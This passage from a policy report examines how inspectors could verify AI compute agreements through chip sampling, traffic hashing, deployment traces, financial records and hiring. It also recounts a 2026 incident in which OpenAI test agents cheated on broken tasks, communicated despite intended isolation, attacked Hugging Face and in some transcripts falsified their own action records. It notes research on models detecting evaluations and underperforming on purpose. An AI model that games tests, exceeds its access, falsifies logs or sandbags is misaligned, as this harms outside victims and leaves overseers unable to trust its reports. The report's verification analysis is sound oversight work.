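Shavit assumes that a cheater gets full speed out of every chip, so a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP needs fewer than 4,000 H100s for a month. On this more cautious assumption, an owner of 100,000 H100s would face 771 inspections a year, compared with about 290 in the example above. Owners might also each contribute a few chips to a run, so he calculated how many inspections would be needed if the whole world were treated as one owner. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he arrived at 232,000 a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Ten million was over five times the world's stock when he wrote, but the seven million Nvidia chips counted earlier are already 70% of that number.

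The sampling argument covers only chips that inspectors know about and that run the required software. Many older chips lack the security features needed to prove that they run it. Some chips would need an exemption for uses such as climate modelling, because nobody can reliably tell those programs from training. How to check the owner's training history is also unsolved. Repeating the run would take as much computing as the original and would probably not reproduce it exactly, and the owner will want to keep the data secret. Shavit presents his system as a design that depends on solving these problems.

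Another proposal monitors a data centre's cables instead of its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in April, would put a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes everything that goes in or out and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. The verifier can later choose any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result. If the operator had answered customers with an undeclared model, repeating the work with the declared one would generally give different answers. A finished model sent out over the cables would show up as a large transfer that the operator had to account for.

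This method uses optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, to give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so the two sides do not have to trust the same processor. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody changed them on the way.

These devices make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but they do not prevent the work itself. They help only if guards or cameras make sure there is no other way out, including an engineer with a drive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator could still smuggle out about 40 megabits a second from a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough for a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect this leak to shrink as inference becomes exactly repeatable, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek says it has achieved in a commercial-scale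 model. Nobody has yet built the complete device, but similar equipment already copies traffic at stock exchanges and on military networks, and the researchers think a few engineers could produce a demonstration in several months.

A rival can also study a permanent record. The article in War on the Rocks warns that reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a state has to consider what its rival may infer from stored data with future AI systems. Hashes are safer than power readings because they mean little without the data behind them. The operator must keep its stored copies secure for as long as the agreement lets inspectors ask for them.

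| Record | What must be in place before the run | What a late inspector can learn | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own logs | Ordinary record-keeping | What the operator claims to have run | In daily use, but the operator can alter them |
| Power readings for the site | Verifier's sealed meter and a list of the site's other rhythms | Whether and when a training-like cycle was present | Simulations |
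| Current readings for a chip | Probe on its supply cable and supervised recordings of all declared work | Whether and when the chip did undeclared work | Experiments on one chip |
| Weight snapshots | Special software on the chips, a chip register and stored training histories | Which model a chip was training and how | Design only |
| Traffic hashes | Devices on every outside link, a guarded building and stored traffic | Whether declared work explains what went in and out | Design and a small software simulation |

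### Arriving with no records

An inspector who arrives late at a site with none of this equipment can still calculate the most computation that could have been done there. Suppose that the state from the opening section declares its 20,000 H100s and inspectors confirm the count a year later. During that year, the chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, or 6.3 × 10²⁶ at full speed. The site therefore could not have broken a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP on its own, whatever the chips were used for. Under a ban at 10²⁵, the same count is almost useless, because the chips could have passed the limit in about two weeks and been used to serve customers for the other fifty weeks.

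Inspectors can count the chips at a site to estimate the most computation a training run could have used, assuming that no other site contributed and that the owner did not remove any chips before the count. Old electricity bills can lower this estimate if they show that the site was nearly idle for several months. If inspectors obtain a file of weights, they know that somebody trained a model, but they may not learn where or when unless one of the engineers tells them.

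Monitoring records begin only when someone installs the equipment, so when an agreement takes effect, the parties will already own models whose training nobody monitored. Inspectors will have to start from the developers' own accounts of how they trained these models. They can rule out an account that claims more computation than the developer's chips could have performed, but they cannot use that limit to detect an understatement, and a developer with something to hide would have more reason to claim too little.

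## What can outsiders see of data, weights, deployments and capabilities?

A developer that has finished an unmonitored training run holds a dataset, a file of weights and a model it can deploy. Inspectors can no longer measure the run, but they can look at what went into the model and what it does afterwards. Most of this evidence comes from people outside the developer, such as website owners, contractors, customers and, in one case from 2026, the victim of an attack.

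### Data

Training data take up very little physical room. Meta says it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At about four bytes each, that is 60 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives. Inspectors could not realistically expect to find something that small by searching buildings.

Outsiders have a better chance of seeing the developer acquire its training data. A publisher that licenses its archive has a contract and often announces it. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, leave entries in the logs of every site they visit. Some, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, identify themselves in those entries, while others hide their identity. Firms that hire people to write or grade answers know which subjects the developer asked about. Other firms sell training environments, which are simulated workplaces or computer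 systems where a model practises a task and a program scores the result. Lawsuits occasionally reveal more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case in which authors accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

All these people see a purchase or a download, but not what the developer did with the data. If an agreement forbade training on data about dangerous viruses, a contract for virologists to write hard questions would deserve a closer look, but a developer needs the same questions to test whether its model refuses to answer them. A crawler can use a false name. A developer may also train on data it collected years ago or on text its earlier models wrote, which leaves no recent purchase to find. Data traces are therefore useful mainly as leads, and Baker and colleagues propose using records of what a developer's chips did to establish which data it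 used.

### Weights

Inspectors who watch a developer delete a model learn that one copy is gone, but not how many remain, because a file of weights can be copied without losing the original. A warhead, by contrast, is in one place at a time. If a state declares 100 warheads and inspectors watch it dismantle one, it has 99 left, assuming the declaration was complete.

A hash can show that two files are identical, so an inspector who holds the hash of a banned model can recognise an exact copy. But changing a single weight out of a trillion produces a different hash, even though the model works as before.

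Copying weights leaves a trace only if somebody is watching the storage system or the network cable at the time. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, and an insider can copy them to a drive instead. The developer's security staff are best placed to notice, though a rival intelligence service might too if it already has access to the network.

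Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can track them. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, analysed an attack on its systems by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) cites as an advantage that no attacker data left the company's environment. A state that wanted to hide its use of a model would have the same privacy.

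Weights can't be used without chips, which can be counted, but a thief could run a stolen model on few enough chips to escape inspection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory, which would fit on 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave 16 H100s unmonitored, although 13 could serve only a few users at a time.

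### Deployments

A developer that sells access to a model has to announce it, set a price and give outsiders access. A rival government can confirm that the model is on sale by opening an account, and customers can test what they bought. Network operators see traffic to the company's servers, and market researchers estimate the number of users. Serving those users also keeps chips busy, often in a daily pattern that follows their waking hours.

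Use inside a laboratory leaves almost none of these traces. There is no product or price, requests can stay inside the company, and the load on the chips looks like any other inference. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of *agents*, models that work through many-step tasks by themselves, for a single set of hacking tests. A few days earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), heavy agent activity had taken down one of its internal services. The company says its products kept working, so customers would have seen no sign of the outage.

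Rules that apply when a company releases a model don't cover its internal use of that model. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets developers deploy a powerful model widely only after testing its risks. A developer that keeps the model to itself never triggers the rule, even if it uses the model for months to write software or do research.

Internal use can also be less closely supervised than public use. OpenAI left its normal deployment safeguards off during the July tests to measure the most its models could do. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the resulting behaviour as unsafe.

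Harack and colleagues want the inspected state to prove what its chips did, because spying reveals too little. For internal deployment, that would mean declaring which models a company runs for its own staff. No outsider has that list today.

### Capabilities

Outsiders can learn what a model can do from its test scores, its outputs and its effects on people. Test scores are the most common evidence, and the developer usually decides which ones to publish.

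Test scores can also mislead when everyone is honest. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites research showing that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. He argues that full access to weights and training logs would not solve this. The problem matters to any inspector because a model that performs badly on purpose would appear to stay within a limit on dangerous abilities. Rost's wider claims about governance rest on one person's ratings of six cases.

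A model's products and effects do not depend on a tester's judgement, but they show only the minimum it can do, because a model that has not solved a hard problem may never have tried. Outsiders see these products and effects only if the developer publishes them or somebody else is affected.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. It had recorded more than 17,000 of their actions, and it could tell that the attacker was an autonomous system and roughly what kind of software directed it, but not which model it used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its own models, and the main model was a research prototype that the company never meant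 to release.

OpenAI did not know this either when Hugging Face published its notice. On 19 July an alert led its security team to unusual activity in its own systems, and on 20 July the company linked that activity to the Hugging Face incident. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), a software developer's summary of an OpenAI talk, the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The first signs of the behaviour went back to 12 May. One team at OpenAI noticed some of it in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not yet understand what it meant. Since OpenAI did not recognise the problem until July, an outside state would have had little chance of seeing it in May.

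| Date | What became public | What another state could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | AI agents attacked Hugging Face; model unknown | Somebody has a system that can run a long intrusion; it could be a company, a state or criminals |
| 21 July | OpenAI (2026) names itself, its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | OpenAI has a stronger model than those it sells |
| 28 July | OpenAI calls the stronger model a prototype never intended for release | Release plans are a poor guide to what a laboratory runs |
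| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports | The prototype is about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and went through training in May and June, on OpenAI's word |

Only the first row comes from a source other than OpenAI and the people it invited. Everything after 16 July depends on OpenAI admitting something embarrassing, which it had strong reasons to do because a victim was already investigating. A government laboratory might have said nothing, and another state would then have known that such a system existed but would have had to find its owner through ordinary intelligence work.

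The METR report shows how much more an insider can see. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

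This access still had limits. OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the later intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, the cuts took out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. There was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls often unreliable. An inspectorate would want to choose the dates itself, but in other respects it would probably not get cooperation this good.

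METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the cases it saw were small, but the weakness matters for any record of AI activity. Inspectors who rely on a developer's logs usually worry that the developer has altered them, whereas here the model altered them without the company's knowledge.

Benchmark scores alone would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, because, according to OpenAI, it did not improve them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. METR found that a mistake in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks turned to cheating, which led them to attack Hugging Face.

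OpenAI says it has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The prototype is a file that can be copied, so nobody outside the company can confirm that no second copy exists. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Hugging Face's investigation became public because the agents reached another firm, whereas an incident that stays within one laboratory has no outside victim to report it.

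### Which model gave this answer?

A *behavioural fingerprint*, a pattern in a model's answers that suggests which model produced them, would have helped Hugging Face. Language models choose each next word by probability, and two models that both write good English assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. Over enough questions, these differences produce recognisable habits in phrasing, formatting and refusals.

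*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies the model behind a service by sending it a fixed set of questions and using a classifier to compare the replies with those of known models. With eight questions, it told 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy. An inspector could ask the questions as an ordinary customer to check whether a public service runs the model its owner declared. But a dishonest operator could recognise the questions and pass them to the declared model.

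Telling whether one model was built from another is harder, because developers often train an existing model further. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure how similarly two models continue the same text and compare the result with the similarity between unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of those that existed. The largest model tested had four billion weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size.

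These rates would look worse in a real search, where few models are likely to be illicit descendants. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models on the market derive from a stolen one, and a test catches 85% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag eight or nine models correctly and about 20 wrongly. That could be enough to decide where to inspect, but it would not support an accusation.

Neither method would have identified Hugging Face's attacker from a log, because both require querying the model. LLMmap's classifier also needs earlier examples of that model's output, which outsiders can't collect if the developer has never let anyone else use it. A test of descent might have pointed to OpenAI if the prototype shared an ancestor with one of the company's public models, but only someone able to query the agents could have run it. A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training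 a model to give a set reply to a secret phrase. An honest state could use this to track its own models, but a state building a model in secret would leave it out.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

OpenAI has repeatedly revealed unreleased models by publishing mathematical results. In February 2026 it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes, and in May it published a disproof of a long-standing conjecture in geometry. On 1 August it published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that each came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The public version, GPT-6 Astra, arrived in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026),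 so the August results gave outsiders about a month's notice of the model.

By then OpenAI was announcing results from another unreleased model. In September it claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It later said that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results.

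Another state could infer from this that OpenAI had a model that could produce original proofs in many areas of mathematics, and the remark about training suggests roughly when the company was training it. If inspectors had meters at its data centres, they would know which weeks of readings to examine. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American, nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, so the ability did not depend on an elaborate arrangement of agents. Outsiders can also see the gap between having a model and selling it, since the model was still not public on 29 November, nearly twelve weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

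The evidence also has clear limits. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI disclosed neither the model's name nor its prompts. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups would suggest a success rate of around 9% if each group answered one problem. The true rate could be higher, since OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower, since some of those are wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts for errors within 24 hours. About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct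 or fixable, but he wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, as an inspector would.

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid without trusting whoever wrote it, which makes mathematics unusually good evidence, but the check does not show who wrote the proof. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. The checked proof may also differ from the published one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean does not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

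Outsiders also see only what the developer chooses to show them. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, but the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. A secret state programme has no reason to publish its results, unlike a company that is proud of its model.

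Electricity records would not have revealed the October work. OpenAI says the average result took as much computing as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service, and it has not translated this into chips. Assume that an hour of this keeps eight H100s busy and that all 4,000 problems took three hours each:

4,000 problems × 3 hours × 8 chips = 96,000 chip-hours

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do that in just under an hour. Even if the assumption about chips is ten times too low, the work would take less than ten hours. The Navier–Stokes proof was more expensive, and reportedly used a large group of agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $5 million would pay for 25 hours on the same 100,000 chips. Normal variation in a monthly electricity bill could easily hide that much use.

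## What do budgets, purchases and company accounts reveal?

A few hours of computing may cost too little to stand out in a month's bills, but the chips are expensive. Ten thousand H100s in servers cost about $350 million at the $35,000 per chip that Epoch AI found in public price lists. The buyer has to raise that money and pay the supplier, which has to record the sale. Publicly traded American companies also have to publish their total sales every three months, and outsiders can use those totals to estimate roughly how many chips were sold.

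### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 July. It began production shipments of its newest generation, Vera Rubin, only in the following quarter, so this estimate assumes that every chip it sold was a B300, the later type of Blackwell. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia receives between $38,000 and $49,000 for each B300. Dividing the revenue by a middle price of $43,000 gives 2.1 million chips, but this is too many, because the revenue also includes other data-centre products.

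The largest of these is networking equipment. Epoch AI found that computing products have brought in 80–85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years. Nvidia's announcement for the July 2026 quarter does not give the split. In the same quarter of 2025, computing brought in $33.8 billion (82%) and networking $7.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts $46 billion revenue in another record quarter*. Software and rented cloud capacity account for 1–5% of the computing revenue.

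Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of the price pays for other components. Epoch AI made its price range wide enough to cover this, so subtracting the cost of those components separately would count it twice.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue | $89.0 billion | $89.0 billion | $89.0 billion |
| Share from computing products | 80% | 82.5% | 85% |
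| Share of that from hardware | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Hardware revenue | $67.6 billion | $71.2 billion | $74.9 billion |
| Price per chip | $49,000 | $43,000 | $38,000 |
| Chips | 1.4 million | 1.7 million | 2.0 million |
| H100-equivalents, at 2.53 per chip | 3.5 million | 4.2 million | 5.0 million |

These totals still include Nvidia's sales of standalone processors and of a separate inference chip, the Groq 3 LPX. Nvidia's announcement gives no revenue for either. Each billion dollars of such sales would lower the middle estimate by about 23,000 chips.

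Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of Nvidia's sales, but they stop in October 2025. For May to July 2025, they imply about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 117% over the following year, so if a dollar bought the same amount of computing power, the figure for May to July 2026 would be about 4.5 million. This is close to the middle of the range in the table, but the two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI also starts from Nvidia's accounts.

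Nvidia's statements about units shipped are a better test. Epoch AI's model estimated that 2.54 million Blackwells had shipped up to October 2025, about 15% fewer than the three million Nvidia had announced. For the Hopper generation, it estimated 4.3 million, compared with Nvidia's four million. If the model still underestimates Blackwell shipments by that much, the true figure for July 2026 is nearer 2.0 million chips than 1.7 million. Epoch AI suspects that the chip prices it assumed may be slightly too high or that it assigned some revenue to the wrong generation.

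The range in the table is 1.5 million H100-equivalents wide, 150 times the size of our hidden cluster. It also covers only Nvidia, whose chips provide a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Google designs its own chips and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI has to work from Broadcom's accounts and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

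There are also delays between making a chip, selling it and switching it on. Nvidia's inventories rose from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July. Epoch AI's separate analysis of chip components therefore adjusts for chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet counted as sales. After delivery, chips may sit unused for months until a building with power is ready.

An inspectorate could use purchase commitments to estimate how fast production will grow before the factories start on the chips. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that by late October Nvidia had committed to $390 billion in purchases from its suppliers, up from $119 billion six months before. Most of the latest increase came from multiyear memory contracts.

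### What capital spending includes

The buyers publish accounts too. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, by the Financial Times's count after first-quarter results. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, puts the figure at $670 billion for America's biggest technology companies, and finds that computers and related equipment make up most of a data centre's capital cost. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia put spending by the top five at nearly $800 billion this year and $1.3 trillion next year.

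Dividing $725 billion by $43,000 gives 17 million chips, which is far too many. Nvidia's largest cloud customers, which it calls hyperscalers, bought $49 billion of its products in the July quarter. At that rate they would spend about $196 billion a year on Nvidia products, a quarter of the $800 billion. The rest pays for chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design themselves, as well as memory, other equipment, buildings and power supplies. Amazon's total also includes warehouses for its retail business.

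Company accounts give only a rough breakdown of capital spending. American firms report one total for purchases of property and equipment, and usually add a note dividing what they own into land and buildings, equipment, and unfinished construction. The equipment line mixes AI chips with ordinary servers, and companies do not have to say how many chips they keep at each site. An analyst can see that a company's spending on equipment has doubled, but not whether the new machines are in Ohio or Malaysia.

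Leases also make spending harder to trace, because the cost of building a rented data centre appears in the landlord's accounts rather than the tenant's. At the Abilene data centre, an analyst would need the records of Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI to connect the spending to the models.

Joint ventures also separate owners from users. In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of a venture to build its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana for about $27 billion. Meta kept 20% and agreed to lease the finished site, so much of the cost is missing from Meta's own capital spending.

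Outside investors may finance more of the industry's AI infrastructure. Nvidia has announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock and four other financial firms, which aim to raise over $500 billion for it. These deals would put more owners between the chipmaker and the people who run the chips. But each lender wants to know what it is paying for, so an inspectorate with legal powers could ask more companies for records.

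Suppliers sometimes disclose how many chips a customer plans to deploy. On an earnings call, Nvidia said that Amazon's cloud division would deploy two million more of its GPUs by the middle of 2028. This figure is much easier to use than a spending total, although it is a plan and does not name any sites.

### Tenders, shipments, power requests and loans

Public bodies usually have to advertise what they buy, and some Chinese tenders have revealed purchases of chips that US rules were meant to keep out of China. In January 2024 Reuters reported more than a hundred tenders in which Chinese state bodies had obtained Nvidia's A100 chip, which the US had restricted in 2022. The Harbin Institute of Technology, a university under US export restrictions, bought six in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model. A purchase of six chips has little military importance, but it showed that a supply route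 existed.

Tenders can also reveal sites. In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to identify plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in western China, most of them in Xinjiang. The documents don't prove that the companies obtained the chips, but they gave satellite analysts places to look. A government that knows rivals read its tenders can stop publishing them, and a military buyer may never have published any.

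Published trade totals revealed the gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures for server trade, but the more detailed filings for individual American exports are closed to the public for commercial and security reasons. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors take a random sample of chips and compare each one's export licence with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the receiving warehouse's log. Forged papers can defeat this check too. Wasil and colleagues point to a more intrusive precedent, the Blue Lantern programme, in which the US State Department checks buyers of American arms before it issues a licence and again after delivery.

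A developer that wants electricity from the grid has to request it, often years ahead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 42 months in Germany. In most of Britain, the grid connection alone can take five years or more. The request gives the site's location and the megawatts needed, so an inspectorate can learn of both before any construction is visible to satellites.

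These requests overstate what companies will build, because developers apply in several places and then choose one. They also leave out sites that run entirely on private generators, which can be worth the expense if they avoid a delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's wait costs a 100 MW American site about $550 million over its lifetime. A secret government project has no customers to lose, so it could accept a long delay if a slower route attracted less attention.

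Loans and bonds can identify the owner of a set of chips. In 2023 CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as collateral. A lender with chips as collateral has good reason to keep a list of them and check that they are still there, as an inspector would. Outsiders usually learn little beyond the size of the loan. A government or company that buys chips with its own cash leaves no loan record.

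### Linking records as banks do

Each of these records looks ordinary on its own. Banks face the same problem with money laundering, where a criminal splits one large sum into many payments that look harmless. In the United States, a bank that notices a payment that doesn't fit a customer's business files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which can compare it with reports from other banks. Wasil and colleagues cite a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme, resulting in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

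One proposal is that governments require banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, watch payments to chipmakers and compare both with customs data. A broader version would also use company registers, tenders, building permits, grid requests and loan filings, and match the records by owner, director and address.

The owner of our hidden cluster could buy the 10,000 H100s through 50 shell companies, each ordering 25 eight-chip servers for about $7 million. A bank would see nothing odd in one such order. But if the companies share a director, draw on the same account or send the servers to the same town, a database linking their records would show a single purchase of $350 million. The owner could use unconnected companies instead, but would have to let more people into the scheme.

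Linking records also produces false alarms. Suppose a register lists 100,000 companies, of which 1% are new, 1% have just bought many servers and 1% have asked for a large power supply. If these signs were unrelated, there would be only about a 10% chance that any company showed all three. But every legitimate data-centre start-up shows all three, so the search would mostly return those companies. Investigators would still have to find out who their customers are.

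Payments add evidence that shipping papers lack. A smuggler can write a false destination on a waybill, but the supplier still expects to be paid, and the bank keeps a record of who sent the money. Exporters can also check a buyer's ownership before a sale. Avellar and Grunewald describe software that searches corporate filings for links to companies under US restrictions. They rate these ownership checks as moderately effective, and rate comparing a buyer's declared use with its usual line of business as less effective. Ownership checks do not reveal what happens to a chip after the sale.

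What financial records reveal depends on who can read them. American authorities can demand information from American banks, and they have some power over foreign banks that handle dollars. If a Chinese state laboratory pays a Chinese chipmaker in yuan, the record stays with Chinese banks. An agreement would have to give inspectors access to it, which states may find as intrusive as a visit to a data centre.

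### Programmes that publish no accounts

Estimates of chip production depend heavily on what the chipmaker discloses. Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker listed in Shanghai, gives the number of units it made and sold in its 2025 annual report. Huawei, also Chinese, is privately held, so Epoch AI relies on outside analysts' estimates, which it enters as 150,000 Ascend 910C chips for each quarter of 2025. Epoch AI advises readers not to take its error ranges for Huawei too literally.

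A military programme may disclose nothing, even in a democracy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War. The Army put the money under broad budget headings such as "Expediting Production", so most members of Congress voted for it without knowing its purpose.

According to Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science adviser Vannevar Bush briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February 1944, when the Manhattan Project needed far more money. They told a few senators that June. The House leaders agreed to get the funds through without a public explanation.

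Keeping a project this large secret took constant effort. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, began asking about a plant in Washington state, and Stimson persuaded him to stop. In 1945 Congressman Albert Engel became suspicious of the spending, and the War Department took him and four colleagues to see the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Both men kept quiet about the project when officials asked them to.

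A secret AI project would need 100,000 H100s to pass 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. With their servers, these would cost about $3.5 billion, before buildings and power. If a government bought them from Nvidia, the sale would count towards the company's revenue, but outsiders would struggle to identify it. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to 25 October, of which $47.5 billion came from customers other than hyperscalers. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. For Nvidia that quarter, the threshold was about $11.6 billion, more than three times the cost of the secret project's servers.

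## What do hiring, staff movements and publications reveal?

By April 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had concluded that the United States had a secret atomic bomb project because he found no new nuclear physics papers in American journals. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, describes this in his 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. According to the biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, Flerov, then a lieutenant in a reconnaissance squadron, noticed the missing articles while following foreign uranium research in his free moments at the front. He wrote to Stalin that April, urging him to start a Soviet project. Leaders of the House of Representatives did not learn about the American project until nearly two years later.

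He was right. American physicists had agreed among themselves in 1940 to keep fission research out of print. The gap was easy to see because physicists had published almost a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery, and people in the field expected more.

However, the same gap could have had an innocent cause. Soviet research in nuclear physics stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work. An American who counted Soviet papers in early 1942 would also have found very few, and might have inferred a bomb project that did not yet exist. It is also unclear how much Flerov's letter changed. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, Soviet intelligence reported British and American work on a bomb. The missing papers supported those reports.

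### How many people there are to watch

Training a frontier model requires people who have done it before, and there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimated the size of several groups that a verifier might follow.

| Group | Rough number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People fit to be trusted with the computing budget for a frontier model | Under 150 | Opinion of David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory |
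| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 | Author lists, plus an allowance |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions | Users of Hugging Face and students of an online course |

The second figure starts from six technical reports by OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, which list 2,708 contributors. Scher and colleagues raised the total to 5,000 because other firms, including Anthropic and xAI, do not publish enough detail to count. Nearly half of the estimate is therefore people not listed in the six reports. The three Chinese reports list 544 people, about half as many as Google's report alone.

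Author lists also include only the people a company chose to credit. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, a total that leaves out the Microsoft staff who ran the computers. For Meta's Llama 3, they counted 529 contributors, while Scher's team counted 559 authors. None of these lists includes the people who built the data centres or supplied the equipment.

A job advertisement for engineers who have trained models across thousands of chips would look odd from an institute with no declared cluster, though an employer can avoid this by recruiting through personal contacts. Patent applications provide later evidence, because patent offices usually publish them 18 months after filing. Under a 1951 law, US agencies can also order an inventor to keep an application secret.

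### How the IAEA reads open sources

The IAEA collects material like this with its Open Source Information System (OSIS), which Krawec (2026) describes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. The software searches the web using a list of nuclear technology keywords and retrieves news reports, government documents, company announcements, scientific papers, social media posts, pictures and recordings. New items arrive twice a day.

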